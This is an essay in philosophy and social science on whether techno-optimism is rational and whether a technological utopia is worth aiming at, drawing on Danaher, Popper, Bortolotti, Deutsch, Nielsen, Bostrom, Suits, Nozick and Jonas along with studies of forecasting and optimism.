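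Refusing to develop new technologies also does harm. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, and would still be killing people if nobody had developed a vaccine. A government can reasonably rely on the record of past technologies to approve another vaccine of a familiar type, but for an invention that could kill everyone, it needs evidence about that particular invention.

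## Can optimism about the future be rational if nobody can predict it?

Danaher considers the irrationality critique the most serious objection to techno-optimism and, in one sense, unanswerable. Doubters can check Pinker's account of the present against data, but no such data exist for 2100. Danaher thinks we can plausibly predict technology a few years ahead, but that predictions beyond that are dubious. If so, confidence about the distant future reflects a person's temperament more than it reflects the world.

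### Smooth curves and lucky breaks

Governments plan climate policy using computer models that estimate how fast clean technology will improve. Keary (2016), in *The new prometheans*, argues that these models rest on a mistaken view of invention, and that policies based on them are "a major gamble". In Danaher's summary of the argument, the modellers assume smooth progress, but technology has advanced in bursts, with long quiet periods and a good deal of luck.

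In a later article, *A green theory of technological change*, Keary argues that technological development is unpredictable because inventors work by trial and error and can't know how many trials they will need. Keary therefore rejects many economists' assumption that a high enough price or tax will bring about the invention people need. Money buys more trials, but it can't guarantee success by a given date. Shuji Nakamura, who developed the bright blue light-emitting diode, spent a year and a half altering his equipment every morning and growing crystals every afternoon before the crystals were good enough. Companies have worked on hydrogen fuel cells for some seventy years, and fuel cells still power very few cars.

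Modellers' forecasts for solar power were far too pessimistic. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen by about 23% over ten years. It actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% in total.

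Extending past trends would have worked better. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies, making forecasts from each date using only earlier costs. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K and the forecaster estimates the average change from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m). The τ term reflects the accumulation of shocks, and the τ²/m term reflects the error in the estimated average change, which is repeated every year.

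Suppose a technology has become 10% cheaper a year for twenty years, with yearly shocks of about 15%. In ten years it should cost about 35% of today's price, with a roughly two-in-three chance of being between 20% and 62%. In twenty years it should cost about 12%, with the same chance of being between 5% and 31%. The forecast is less precise over the longer period but still useful.

Way and colleagues conclude that the costs of such technologies are predictable even though the particular innovations that lower them are not. But their method requires years of data, so it can't be applied to a machine that nobody has built. The cost of most technologies has also stayed roughly constant after inflation, and capturing carbon dioxide costs no less than it did when companies began doing it commercially fifty years ago. Keary's warning is therefore sound for plans that depend on cheap carbon capture,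 but not for those that depend on cheap solar panels.

### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper gave a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Danaher mentions in a footnote:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history.

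Popper thought the second premise was a matter of logic. If we knew today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel. To predict it, this person has to say what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it.

This shows that we can't predict what a discovery will contain, though we can sometimes predict that somebody will make one. Popper himself accepted predictions about what will happen under given conditions, and objected to grand prophecies such as Marx's. A person who has finished every Monday crossword for ten years can expect to finish next Monday's without knowing any of the answers. But a crossword's setter guarantees that it has an answer, whereas an affordable cure for ageing may not exist.

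Late in life, Popper called optimism a duty, because the future is open and depends partly on what each of us does.

### The charge of superstition

*Techno-Optimism and Rational Superstition* (Wilson, 2017) accuses techno-optimists of something close to magical thinking. Wilson's example is a scene from the film *Interstellar* in which a robot calculates that docking with a damaged, spinning spaceship is impossible, the pilot replies that it is necessary, and the docking succeeds. Wilson argues that optimism is fine when we know the odds favour us, but that when we don't know the odds, it is rational to stay neutral. In Wilson's view, anyone who still calls for optimism must be assuming that the future somehow influences the present to reward the right attitude.

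An attitude can affect the future much more simply, by changing what people do. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Wilson discusses self-fulfilling prophecies but wrongly treats them as relatives of backward causation. The charge is fair only against people who expect a good attitude to work even if nobody acts.

By the end of the article, Wilson extends the charge to all reasoning about the future. David Hume pointed out that we can't prove that the future will resemble the past, so even someone who expects the sun to rise is making a leap of faith. Wilson therefore grants a practical case for techno-optimism. This is too generous to the optimist, since we have far better evidence for tomorrow's sunrise than for a cure for ageing.

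Wilson makes a more useful point with the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society could easily change it but doesn't yet know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Optimists who plan to correct mistakes as they appear need an answer to this.

### Danaher's two quick replies

Danaher's first reply is that if the good prevails now, optimists only have to believe that society can keep what it has, without predicting any marvels. This belief is more modest, but it is still a forecast, and keeping what we have may require inventions. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, so to keep curing today's infections, doctors will need antibiotics that don't exist yet. The reply also doesn't help anyone who thinks the bad prevails now.

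Danaher also points out that pessimists can't see the future either. Wilson had already argued that neither attitude is warranted without known probabilities. But this is a reason to suspend judgment, just as gamblers who know nothing about the horses have no good reason to bet. By itself, Danaher's reply supports only the weakest form of optimism, the view that the good could possibly prevail.

### Agency-based techno-optimism

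Danaher's main answer gives up on confident prediction and relies on what people can do together. It consists of four claims, whose wording Danaher took largely from an anonymous reviewer:

1. It is rational to believe that technology possibly, and perhaps probably, plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails.
2. Whether this happens depends to a meaningful extent on people collectively choosing the right goals, making the effort and building the necessary institutions.
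3. Believing that we can achieve this makes it more likely, because it makes us more likely to act in the ways required.
4. We should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

Few people would deny that a good outcome is possible or that human choices affect it. The argument depends mostly on the psychological claim that believing in a good outcome helps bring it about.

Danaher takes this idea from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, whose theory he had discussed on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). In *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (2018), Bortolotti asks why some unjustified optimistic beliefs help people while others harm them. Some psychologists think only true beliefs help, while others think small distortions help and large ones don't. Bortolotti thinks the size of the distortion matters much less than its effect on behaviour. In her view, a belief helps if it makes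 people feel competent and makes their goal seem desirable and attainable, so that they keep going after a setback, but it does harm if it makes them feel invulnerable.

### Couples and patients

In a 1996 study, Sandra Murray, John Holmes and Dale Griffin asked both partners in about 120 dating couples to rate themselves and each other three times over a year. The researchers counted people as idealising their partners if they rated them more highly than the partners rated themselves. Couples who idealised each other most were the most likely to stay together, and over the year people came to see themselves more as their partners saw them.

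The researchers didn't assign anyone to idealise a partner, so good relationships may have produced the high ratings. Bortolotti also cites a study of long-married couples in which the more realistic partners were more satisfied. James McNulty and Benjamin Karney followed 82 newlywed couples for four years in *Positive Expectations in the Early Years of Marriage* (2004). High expectations went with lasting satisfaction among couples who handled their problems well, but with a steeper decline in satisfaction among those who handled them badly. This suggests that societies with poor institutions may have little to gain from high hopes.

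Shelley Taylor and colleagues (1992) questioned about 550 gay and bisexual men who knew whether they had HIV. The infected men were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than the uninfected men were. More optimistic men also tended to have healthier habits and to avoid the problem less. Healthy habits couldn't keep most infected men from eventually developing AIDS, but the drug combinations that arrived in 1996 could. An infected man who had insisted he would never develop AIDS may well have turned out to be right if he lived long enough to get the drugs, but mostly because of other people's research.

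In an earlier study, Taylor, Rosemary Lichtman and Joanne Wood (1984) interviewed 78 women with breast cancer. Those who believed they could control their cancer were coping better psychologically, and so were those who believed that someone else, such as a doctor, could control it. Some women insisted they had recovered although their records showed the disease was progressing. The study measured how well the women were coping, not how long they lived. When James Coyne and colleagues (2007) followed 1,093 patients with head and neck cancer, emotional well-being didn't predict survival.

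The results for heart disease are better. Alan Rozanski and colleagues (2019) pooled 15 studies of nearly 230,000 people and found that more optimistic people had about a 35% lower risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. These studies also only observed people, so good health may explain some of the optimism, although many of the researchers tried to adjust for this.

Danaher also relies on *Optimism and Hope in Chronic Disease* (2017), a research review by Schiavon and colleagues. Much of the research it covers concerns dispositional optimism, a general tendency to expect good things. Bortolotti describes that tendency as a fairly stable trait, whereas Danaher wants us to cultivate a belief. John Malouff and Nicola Schutte (2017) pooled 29 studies of exercises meant to increase optimism and found a moderate effect, so the trait isn't quite fixed, although higher questionnaire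 scores don't necessarily mean better health.

Optimism can also backfire. Bortolotti reports a study of students who overrated their own academic ability. They felt better at first, but their grades were no higher than those of the realists, and they gradually lost interest in their studies and decided that grades didn't matter much. In February 2020, according to The Brains Blog, people in many European countries put their risk of catching COVID-19 at around 1%, although leading epidemiologists had said that the virus could infect 40 to 70% of the world's population.

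### From one patient to eight billion people

Unlike a patient who takes up exercise, someone who works for a better future for humanity gets almost none of the benefit personally, and so is tempted to let others do the work. Suppose a million people would each gain $10,000 from a new drug, and a $100 donation from any one of them raises the chance of success by one in a million. The donation is worth $10,000 to the group but only one cent to the donor. Confidence that the project will succeed doesn't change this, and a confident donor may even conclude that the $100 isn't needed.

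Confidence in other people is more useful. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would pay into a common fund for each amount the others might give. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Believing that others will do their share can therefore lead some people to do theirs. A government can also collect the $100 as a tax, in which case only the people who vote for the tax need to be optimistic.

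Shared optimism can also work through prices. According to Wright's law, a product gets cheaper by a fixed percentage each time its total production to date doubles. If that percentage is 20% for solar panels, a government that expects cheap solar power can help make its expectation come true by subsidising the early, expensive panels, because the subsidies raise production and production lowers the price. Germany did roughly this from 2000, and it is the best example of Danaher's third claim.

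The evidence can't easily show whether effort lowers costs or whether they would fall anyway. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year whatever anyone decides. Wright's law instead ties falling costs to total production, but if production doubles every two years, it also predicts a steady fall, of about 11% a year, so both laws fit the same data. Way and colleagues report that forecasts from the two are about equally accurate. They prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress.

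Optimism about technology can also give people an excuse to wait. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson trace forty years of promises, from nuclear power to machines that remove carbon from the air. They argue that each promise made it easier for governments to put off cutting emissions. In Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won’t save the planet*, they add that the delay need not be deliberate. Their history can't show that governments would have done more without the promises, but their argument has some experimental support. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that people who read an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions were less motivated to help than people who read a pessimistic one.

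The German subsidies and the promises of carbon removal were both optimistic, but the subsidies required immediate spending, while the promises mostly let people postpone it. Wagner (2023) therefore argues that anyone who thinks new technology is the answer to climate change should want governments to speed up its use.

### Would fear work as well?

If the purpose of optimism is to make people act, pessimists can reply that fear does this too. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought fear the better guide. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested a similar idea with thirty groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay some of it into a climate fund over ten rounds. If the group raised €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they all risked losing it.

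| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | What someone who pays nothing can expect to keep if it fails | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. The danger motivated people only when it was very likely, and even then half the groups failed.

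Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled studies with more than 27,000 participants in total on the effects of frightening messages. The messages worked moderately well, and better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. That supports Bortolotti's emphasis on agency but not a preference for optimism, because people can be very frightened of a danger and still believe they can do something about it.

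### A useful belief and a true one

Even if a belief is useful, that may not be a good reason to hold it. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you would have an excellent reason to want the belief and no evidence for it.

Self-fulfilling beliefs are different because holding them changes the evidence. Suppose a project's chance of success rises evenly from 30% if nobody believes in it to 60% if everyone is certain it will succeed. The chance is then 0.3 + 0.3*c*, where *c* is people's confidence, and the two are equal only at about 43%. People who are more confident than that improve the chance of success but still overestimate it.

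False confidence is dangerous because a belief that motivates people also guides their other decisions. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship. His optimism leads him to skip the repairs and send the ship to sea full of emigrants, and he collects the insurance when it sinks.

Danaher avoids much of this problem because he recommends believing that humanity *can* succeed, not that it will. Ordinary evidence can support that belief, so nobody has to deceive themselves. But the studies of patients support his view less directly, because the patients often believed they *would* stay well, despite the medical evidence.

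People can also act without believing that they will succeed, as a mountain rescue team can. Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, argues that hope can help people persevere, partly by affecting how they direct their attention when an outcome is risky. If hope can motivate people, Danaher's fourth claim is stronger than he needs. We should act as if we thought success was possible and worth the effort, and base our estimate of the odds on the evidence.

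### Deutsch and Nielsen

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, defends a form of optimism that involves no forecast. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that if the laws of nature don't forbid a change, the only thing that can prevent people from making it is not knowing how. He reasons that if something else always prevented it, that regularity would itself be a law of nature. Deutsch concludes that problems are inevitable but soluble, and that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge.

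A solvable problem may go unsolved for a very long time. Antibiotics can cure plague, and the laws of nature allowed them in 1348 too, but the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people. *How to Think about Progress*, an excerpt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes the expectation that a technological fix will arrive "in the nick of time" as a leap of faith. Deutsch doesn't make that leap, since he accepts that civilisation could perish, but his principle doesn't help us judge how likely that is.

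Deutsch's reasoning applies equally to weapons. If physics permits a device that would let one person destroy a continent, only ignorance prevents people from building it. Deutsch answers that open societies create knowledge faster than their enemies and should use this advantage to stay ahead.

Nielsen, a physicist who had worked on AI, wrote *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) after a personal crisis in which he considered taking his book on neural networks offline. He asks whether people will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks they probably will if research continues under present institutions, and that AI far more capable than humans would make this happen sooner. He admits that he has no detailed proof, but anyone who could describe such a recipe convincingly would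 have a good reason to keep it secret.

Other inventions can make some of these recipes harmless, but Nielsen thinks the only defence against others may be not to develop them. He quotes John von Neumann, who in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) rejected any general cure and trusted instead in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Deutsch and Nielsen both think the future depends on what people choose to learn, but faster research alone is a weaker defence than Deutsch suggests. Suppose it takes one year to develop a dangerous virus and ten years to develop a vaccine against it. If both projects start today, the virus will exist for nine years before the vaccine does. Doubling the speed of all research cuts this gap to four and a half years, while starting the vaccine nine years earlier eliminates it.

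## Is a technological utopia a good thing to aim at?

A utopia can be a bad goal for two reasons. Life there might be pointless, or it might be wonderful but people might do terrible things to reach it. Danaher and Bostrom have written mainly about the risk of pointlessness, while Karl Popper and Hans Jonas worried more about what people would do to get there.

### The case against work

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that humans are becoming obsolete and that this is an opportunity. Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, quotes his definition of obsolescence as being "no longer useful or used", which is different from dying out. Machines will do more and more of people's jobs, and Danaher wants to speed this up because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time.

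Danaher defines work as anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay, which includes looking after a neighbour's children for wages but not looking after your own. He objects to the labour market as a whole more than to any particular job. Employers control many of their workers' waking hours, and some also police what staff say online at the weekend. Platforms such as Uber have replaced some steady jobs with strings of short tasks that come without sick pay. Rewards are very unequal, and work takes far more time than the paid hours because people also train for it, travel to it and recover from it. Workers can rarely escape these problems by resigning, since the next employer operates in the same market. He therefore tells readers they should hate their jobs even if they enjoy them.

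This is hard to reconcile with Danaher's defence of optimism, where he trusts people's own judgments of their lives over Schopenhauer's. Nearly nine in ten American workers told the Pew Research Center in 2024 that they were at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs, yet here he rejects their judgment. He could answer that people judge the life they have much better than one they have never tried, just as a clerk who was content with a six-day week in 1900 didn't know how much he would value a free Saturday.

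Other philosophers think paid work provides things besides money. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016) list four: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. Danaher's side can reply that a choir or a lifeboat crew provides all four without wages. The misery of unemployed people looks like evidence against this, but some of that misery seems to come from failing to do what everyone expects. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although little else about their days changed. If nobody expected anyone to work, that source of unhappiness might disappear. (Retired people can usually look back on some years of work, though, and a generation that never had jobs could not.)

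### What else would the machines take over?

Danaher welcomes machines at work but fears them elsewhere. He thinks they threaten human flourishing in five ways:

- They block achievement, by doing the difficult things first or better.
- They make the world harder to understand, so that people follow advice they can't check. He calls this "techno-superstition".
- They distract people and monopolise their attention.
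- They manipulate people and weaken their autonomy.
- They turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive benefits and no longer bring about change themselves.

The damage to achievement is the hardest to prevent, because it happens even if the machines work perfectly and nobody misuses them. According to the philosopher Gwen Bradford, an achievement requires a difficult process and a person who competently causes the result. Suppose a doctor spends five years looking for a cure, and then a machine finds it in an afternoon. The patients are just as well off as if she had found it, but she hasn't achieved anything. Even if she switched the machine on, that would hardly count as an achievement, because it isn't difficult and doesn't use her medical skill.

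People need something else to do if they hand over medicine, science and government to machines along with office work. That doesn't justify letting patients die so that doctors can feel accomplished, and Danaher doesn't suggest it does.

### Purpose in a solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the most extreme version of this problem. He assumes that AI hasn't killed anyone, that people still broadly control it, and that technology has developed about as far as it can, so machines do everything better and more cheaply than people. He distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which people have no jobs, from "deep redundancy", in which they also have no practical reason to do most of what they now do in their free time. Today, people without jobs can still exercise to stay fit, study to learn things or redecorate their homes. In a "solved world", a drug could keep them fit, a device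 could put the knowledge into their brains, and a robot could decorate their homes more to their taste than they could.

Even friends may become less useful to each other. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview with Bostrom, the host Spencer Greenberg recalls a friend who said she still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this wasn't true of all her friends. Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's external skeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He asks whether people without such necessities would turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

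He answers by adding good things one at a time. Before starting, he points out that simply getting rid of what is bad for humans and animals might be reason enough to want such a world. Then he adds:

1. **Pleasure.** Bostrom thinks people who sneer at it might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer.
2. **Experience with content.** People could take pleasure in beauty or in understanding something, instead of just feeling good.
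3. **Artificial purpose.** People could set themselves arbitrary goals, as golfers do, and include in each goal a rule against shortcuts. A golfer can't carry the ball to the hole, and someone in a solved world couldn't ask the AI to do the task.

*Deep Utopia* also allows for some purposes that people don't have to invent. If a mother wants her son to visit, a robot that is better company is no substitute, because she wants to see him in particular. This exception to the rule that machines do everything better covers a good deal of family life and friendship, but it offers much less purpose to people who have no one who particularly wants to see them.

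A frequent objection is that a technological utopia would be boring. Bostrom can reply that people with such technology could alter their minds so that they never felt bored. But a man who spends a thousand years counting blades of grass is living a boring life even if he never feels bored. The better reply is that such a world would contain so much music and so many people and puzzles that no one would run out of them for a very long time.

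The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Hanania's *Humans Were Never in Control* (2026), complains that futurists expect output to grow a hundredfold or more and yet offer "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". Bostrom's explanation for this reaction is that people form their goals in their present circumstances, so a very different life seems like somebody else's. He notes that medieval peasants dreamed of a land where they could eat and rest as much as they liked. Many people now have full fridges and free weekends and don't think they live in paradise. The peasants were still right to want the food, even though it hasn't made their descendants as satisfied as they imagined.

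### Cyborgs or games?

Danaher considers two kinds of utopia that might protect people from the threats he lists. In the cyborg utopia, people keep up with machines by merging with them, for example through brain implants. As Vector explains, this would let humans remain economically valuable. Danaher defends the idea at length but then rejects it, partly because it may be impractical and partly because of the ethical risks.

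The greatest attraction of implants is that they could help people keep their jobs, but this is also a drawback, since Danaher wants people to be free of work. If one accountant gets an implant to keep her job, her colleagues need one too, and soon they are all working as hard as before and also owe money to the manufacturer. Implants may not preserve human achievement either. If a chip finds the answer, putting that chip in the accountant's head instead of on her desk doesn't obviously make finding the answer her achievement.

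Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, in which people "retreat from reality". For him, the main feature of virtual activities is that little of practical importance depends on them, so a football match in the park can qualify as easily as one on a screen. He also argues that much of what we call real is already virtual, and that much of what we call virtual is real. A banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable, while two people who meet in an online game can become real friends.

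He takes much of his account of this life from the philosopher Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In full, the definition has four parts, which a 400-metre race illustrates:

1. There is a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as being the first to cross a line on the ground.
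2. The players may use only some of the possible means. They can run round the track but can't cut across the grass.
3. The rules ban more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
4. The players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

Suits imagines a utopia in which machines provide everything on demand, people have no psychological troubles and science has no questions left. He concludes that playing games is all that remains to do. One of his characters, John Striver, gets bored and wants to build a house. Another, William Seeker, wants to make scientific discoveries. Both could have what they want immediately, so if they insist on working for it, they are playing games by Suits's definition, and carpentry and science would survive in his utopia as games like golf.

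Suits himself wasn't sure people would be content with this. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, the main character has a vision in which most people decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game, and start persuading themselves that their carpentry is necessary after all.

In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka agrees with Suits that games are valuable because they are difficult, but he thinks it is more admirable to succeed at something equally difficult that also has a good result. We honour a great medical researcher more than a great chess player, for example. If Hurka is right, a world that replaces medical research with chess loses something, even if people try just as hard.

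This is a fair point, but it's a weak reason to prefer our world, because ending disasters matters much more than preserving the heroic careers that depend on them. A firefighter may find her greatest purpose in rescuing people, but it would still be wrong of her to wish for more fires.

However, the defence works only if the disasters have ended. It would be shameful for a rich society to withdraw into games while children are still dying of malaria. The defence also doesn't remove the threat of becoming a moral patient, because players can make thousands of decisions inside a game and still have no say over who runs the servers or distributes the food. Danaher's virtual utopia therefore needs a government that its citizens control, and too much depends on governing for it to count as a game.

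### Would you plug in?

Critics of virtual lives often appeal to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank and forgot you were there. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just experience doing them.

Unlike the people in Nozick's tank, Danaher's players know they are playing, can compete against real people, and win by their own skill. Nozick's objection therefore doesn't apply to a chess tournament, even one held in virtual reality.

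The intuition about the tank may also be less reliable than it seems. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. If people cared only about contact with reality, nearly everyone should have left in both cases. People seem to dislike plugging in partly because they would have to give up the life they have, and the same attachment may explain why hardly any description of utopia appeals to them.

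### Nozick's framework

People don't have to agree on one best game. In the last part of the same book, Nozick looks for the best possible world for everyone, starting with a thought experiment. Suppose you can create any world you like, with any inhabitants, but they can do the same and leave yours for theirs. If you create a world in which everyone adores and serves you, your subjects will soon create one without you. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants would rather move to another world that would last. So other people will want you in their world only if they gain from having you there.

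Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick proposes the nearest equivalent, a framework in which people can found communities of any kind, join any that will accept them, and leave. He thought it absurd that a single kind of community could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. Danaher adopts this framework under the name "metautopia". It suits his virtual utopia because a computer can hold a great many worlds, while communities on land compete for space.

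One difficulty with Nozick's framework is that people who leave a community may lose their friends, their savings or the only way of life they understand. Children are an even harder case, as Nozick admitted, because parents choose a community for them and may never tell them about the others. The framework therefore needs a state with enough power to protect the right to leave, and probably also to inspect the schools. Its citizens will disagree about how to use that power.

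Nozick's framework isn't neutral between all utopias either. He distinguished utopians who would force everyone into one pattern, those who would only try to persuade everyone, and those who just want their pattern to exist somewhere. The framework has to prevent the first group from getting what it wants.

### Popper on blueprints

Most of the utopias in Plato's and More's tradition make no such allowance for disagreement. Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture of 1947, argues that aiming at an ideal society leads to violence, however kind the people who aim at it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

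1. Utopians think that political action is rational only if people first decide what the ideal society would be, and then plan how to reach it.
2. Science can't choose between ultimate ends, and people disagree about the ideal, so argument won't always settle the matter.
3. Utopians must therefore win over or crush those who have a different ideal.
4. The road to the ideal society is long, and people's ideas change on the way. If the goal changes too, the sacrifices already made may have led in the wrong direction.
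5. To keep the goal fixed, utopians have to suppress criticism, so their society becomes a tyranny.

Popper also objects to sacrificing living people for later ones. He says that all generations pass, so none is merely a means to another. If we may sacrifice this generation for the next, the next may have to be sacrificed for the one after it, and nobody ever enjoys the result.

In the same lecture he supports ambitious reforms, including an international police force and a minimum income for everybody. He advises picking the most urgent evils, such as poverty, disease and illiteracy, attacking them directly, and leaving happiness to people's private efforts. He thinks people can agree much more easily on what is intolerable than on what is ideal. Bostrom, who has spent years trying to imagine an attractive utopia, somewhat agrees. In the Clearer Thinking interview he says that our world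 without childhood leukaemia "seems just better", but that if we keep adding improvements, the world eventually stops being appealing.

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper adds an argument based on how little we know about the effects of reforms. The cautious reformer, whom he calls a "piecemeal engineer", makes changes small enough to tell what caused what. If a government reorganises farms, schools and taxes in the same year and bread runs out, nobody can be sure which change to reverse.

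*Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism (2018)* reduces Popper's case that utopianism inevitably leads to violence to three assumptions: people have different ultimate ends, these ends sometimes conflict, and reason can't resolve the conflict. Even if all three are true, violence doesn't follow, because people who can't agree can vote, compromise or live apart, as they would in Nozick's framework. Popper's conclusion requires utopians who think achieving only half of their plan is worthless. Many twentieth-century revolutionaries thought this way, but Etzler, who only wanted to sell shares, did not.

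Popper also goes too far when he says we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that if misery were all that mattered, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. Popper can avoid this conclusion because he was proposing a rule for governments, not a complete theory of value, but he has to admit that happy lives are worth protecting too.

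### Sand's reply

Sand rejects Popper's distinction between piecemeal reform and utopian planning. Conscription is an ordinary policy of liberal states, but it affects everyone of a certain age and takes away their liberty. France and the United States became liberal states through revolutions. Popper himself concedes that the difference is less about size than about caution and readiness for surprises. Sand replies that caution isn't always possible, since a government facing an invasion, a pandemic or rapid climate change can't always try something small and wait for the results.

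Emergencies are a better example than conscription. Germany dropped conscription and has since debated bringing it back, which is the kind of correction Popper wanted governments to be able to make. Popper can say that resisting an invader is a fight against an obvious evil, so it doesn't require a utopia, but he gives little guidance on what to do in an emergency when a government has only one try.

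Sand also points out that many utopian writers never meant anyone to build their utopias. More's *Utopia* can make readers question private property without being a set of instructions. Sand thinks technological utopias are useful in the same way, because they make people ask whether scarcity or death, which theories of justice take for granted, has to be permanent. This defends utopian books against Popper's criticism, but not companies that raise money to carry out utopian plans.

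Popper's own method, piecemeal reform aimed at concrete evils, could take us surprisingly far towards a technological utopia. Governments eradicated smallpox this way, without a picture of an ideal society. If ageing is also a concrete evil, curing it would be piecemeal reform too. Transhumanists and their critics disagree about whether ageing is an evil, so agreeing on evils is not always as easy as Popper thought.

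### The horizon

Danaher accepts Popper's criticism of blueprints and says he wouldn't want to live in Plato's or More's ideal society. But he borrows the philosopher Christopher Yorke's distinction between "blueprint" utopianism, which describes the ideal society in detail, and "horizonal" utopianism, in which people aim for a society that keeps experimenting and improving, with no final destination. H. G. Wells wrote in *A Modern Utopia* (1905) that a utopia must be "not static but kinetic".

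Danaher's horizonal utopia avoids the quarrel over one final plan, and a society that expects to change its aims needn't punish people for changing their minds. But it is still open to Popper's objection about sacrifice. If the goal always recedes, somebody will always want to sacrifice the present for a better future.

Avoiding a blueprint also doesn't prevent tyranny. McManus (2026) recalls in *Utopia and the socialist imagination* that Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future. The 1951 review *The Politics of Democracy* explains, in its account of Popper, that Marx expected history to work out the details. The states that later claimed to follow Marx still killed millions of people. Rights that hold today, whatever the future promises, seem to be what protects people, and a horizonal utopia needs them as much as any other.

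### Jonas and the bad prophecy

Hans Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) partly against the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose *The Principle of Hope* had defended utopian longing. Jonas's rule is that when people disagree about what a technology will do, we should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss. He gives several reasons:

- Evolution takes small steps and can survive many mistakes. Modern technology takes huge ones, so a mistake may be impossible to undo.
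- Once a technology is spreading, it gathers a momentum of its own, and people find it hard to stop or correct.
- People may gamble with what belongs to them, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity, which belongs to no one person or generation.

Jonas allows a desperate gamble to save humanity from destruction, but not to improve its condition, because people can live without perfection. This rules out risking everyone's survival to build a utopia, even if the attempt would probably succeed.

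Jonas also defends prophets of doom who turn out to be wrong, since people heed such prophecies to keep them from coming true. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. From 1987, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the ozone layer is recovering. Someone who didn't know about the phase-out could conclude that the chemists had exaggerated.

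The main difficulty with Jonas's rule is that people can predict disaster from almost any choice, including doing nothing. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing for this reason. A powerful technology might destroy us, but without it we might lack the means to stop the next plague. Jonas can narrow his rule to threats against humanity's existence, which excludes most everyday alarms. But when both choices carry such a threat, the rule can't decide between them, and we have to ask which threat is more likely.

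Jonas's politics should also worry anyone who agrees with Popper. Jonas thought democracies might be bad at demanding sacrifices for the distant future, and he seriously considered whether a well-informed tyranny would do better. Popper's argument also applies to some anti-utopians, because a ruler who believes only he can prevent the end of the world has as strong an excuse for silencing critics as one who believes he is building a utopia.

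### One per cent a year

Kevin Kelly, the enthusiast for the Technium, rejects both utopia and dystopia and has proposed "protopia" instead since 2011. *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as a future that gets 1% or 2% better each year. If the improvement compounds, things would be about 2.7 times as good after a century at 1% a year, and about seven times as good at 2%. Most people wouldn't notice the improvement, because in any one year the world can be 49% terrible and 51% good.

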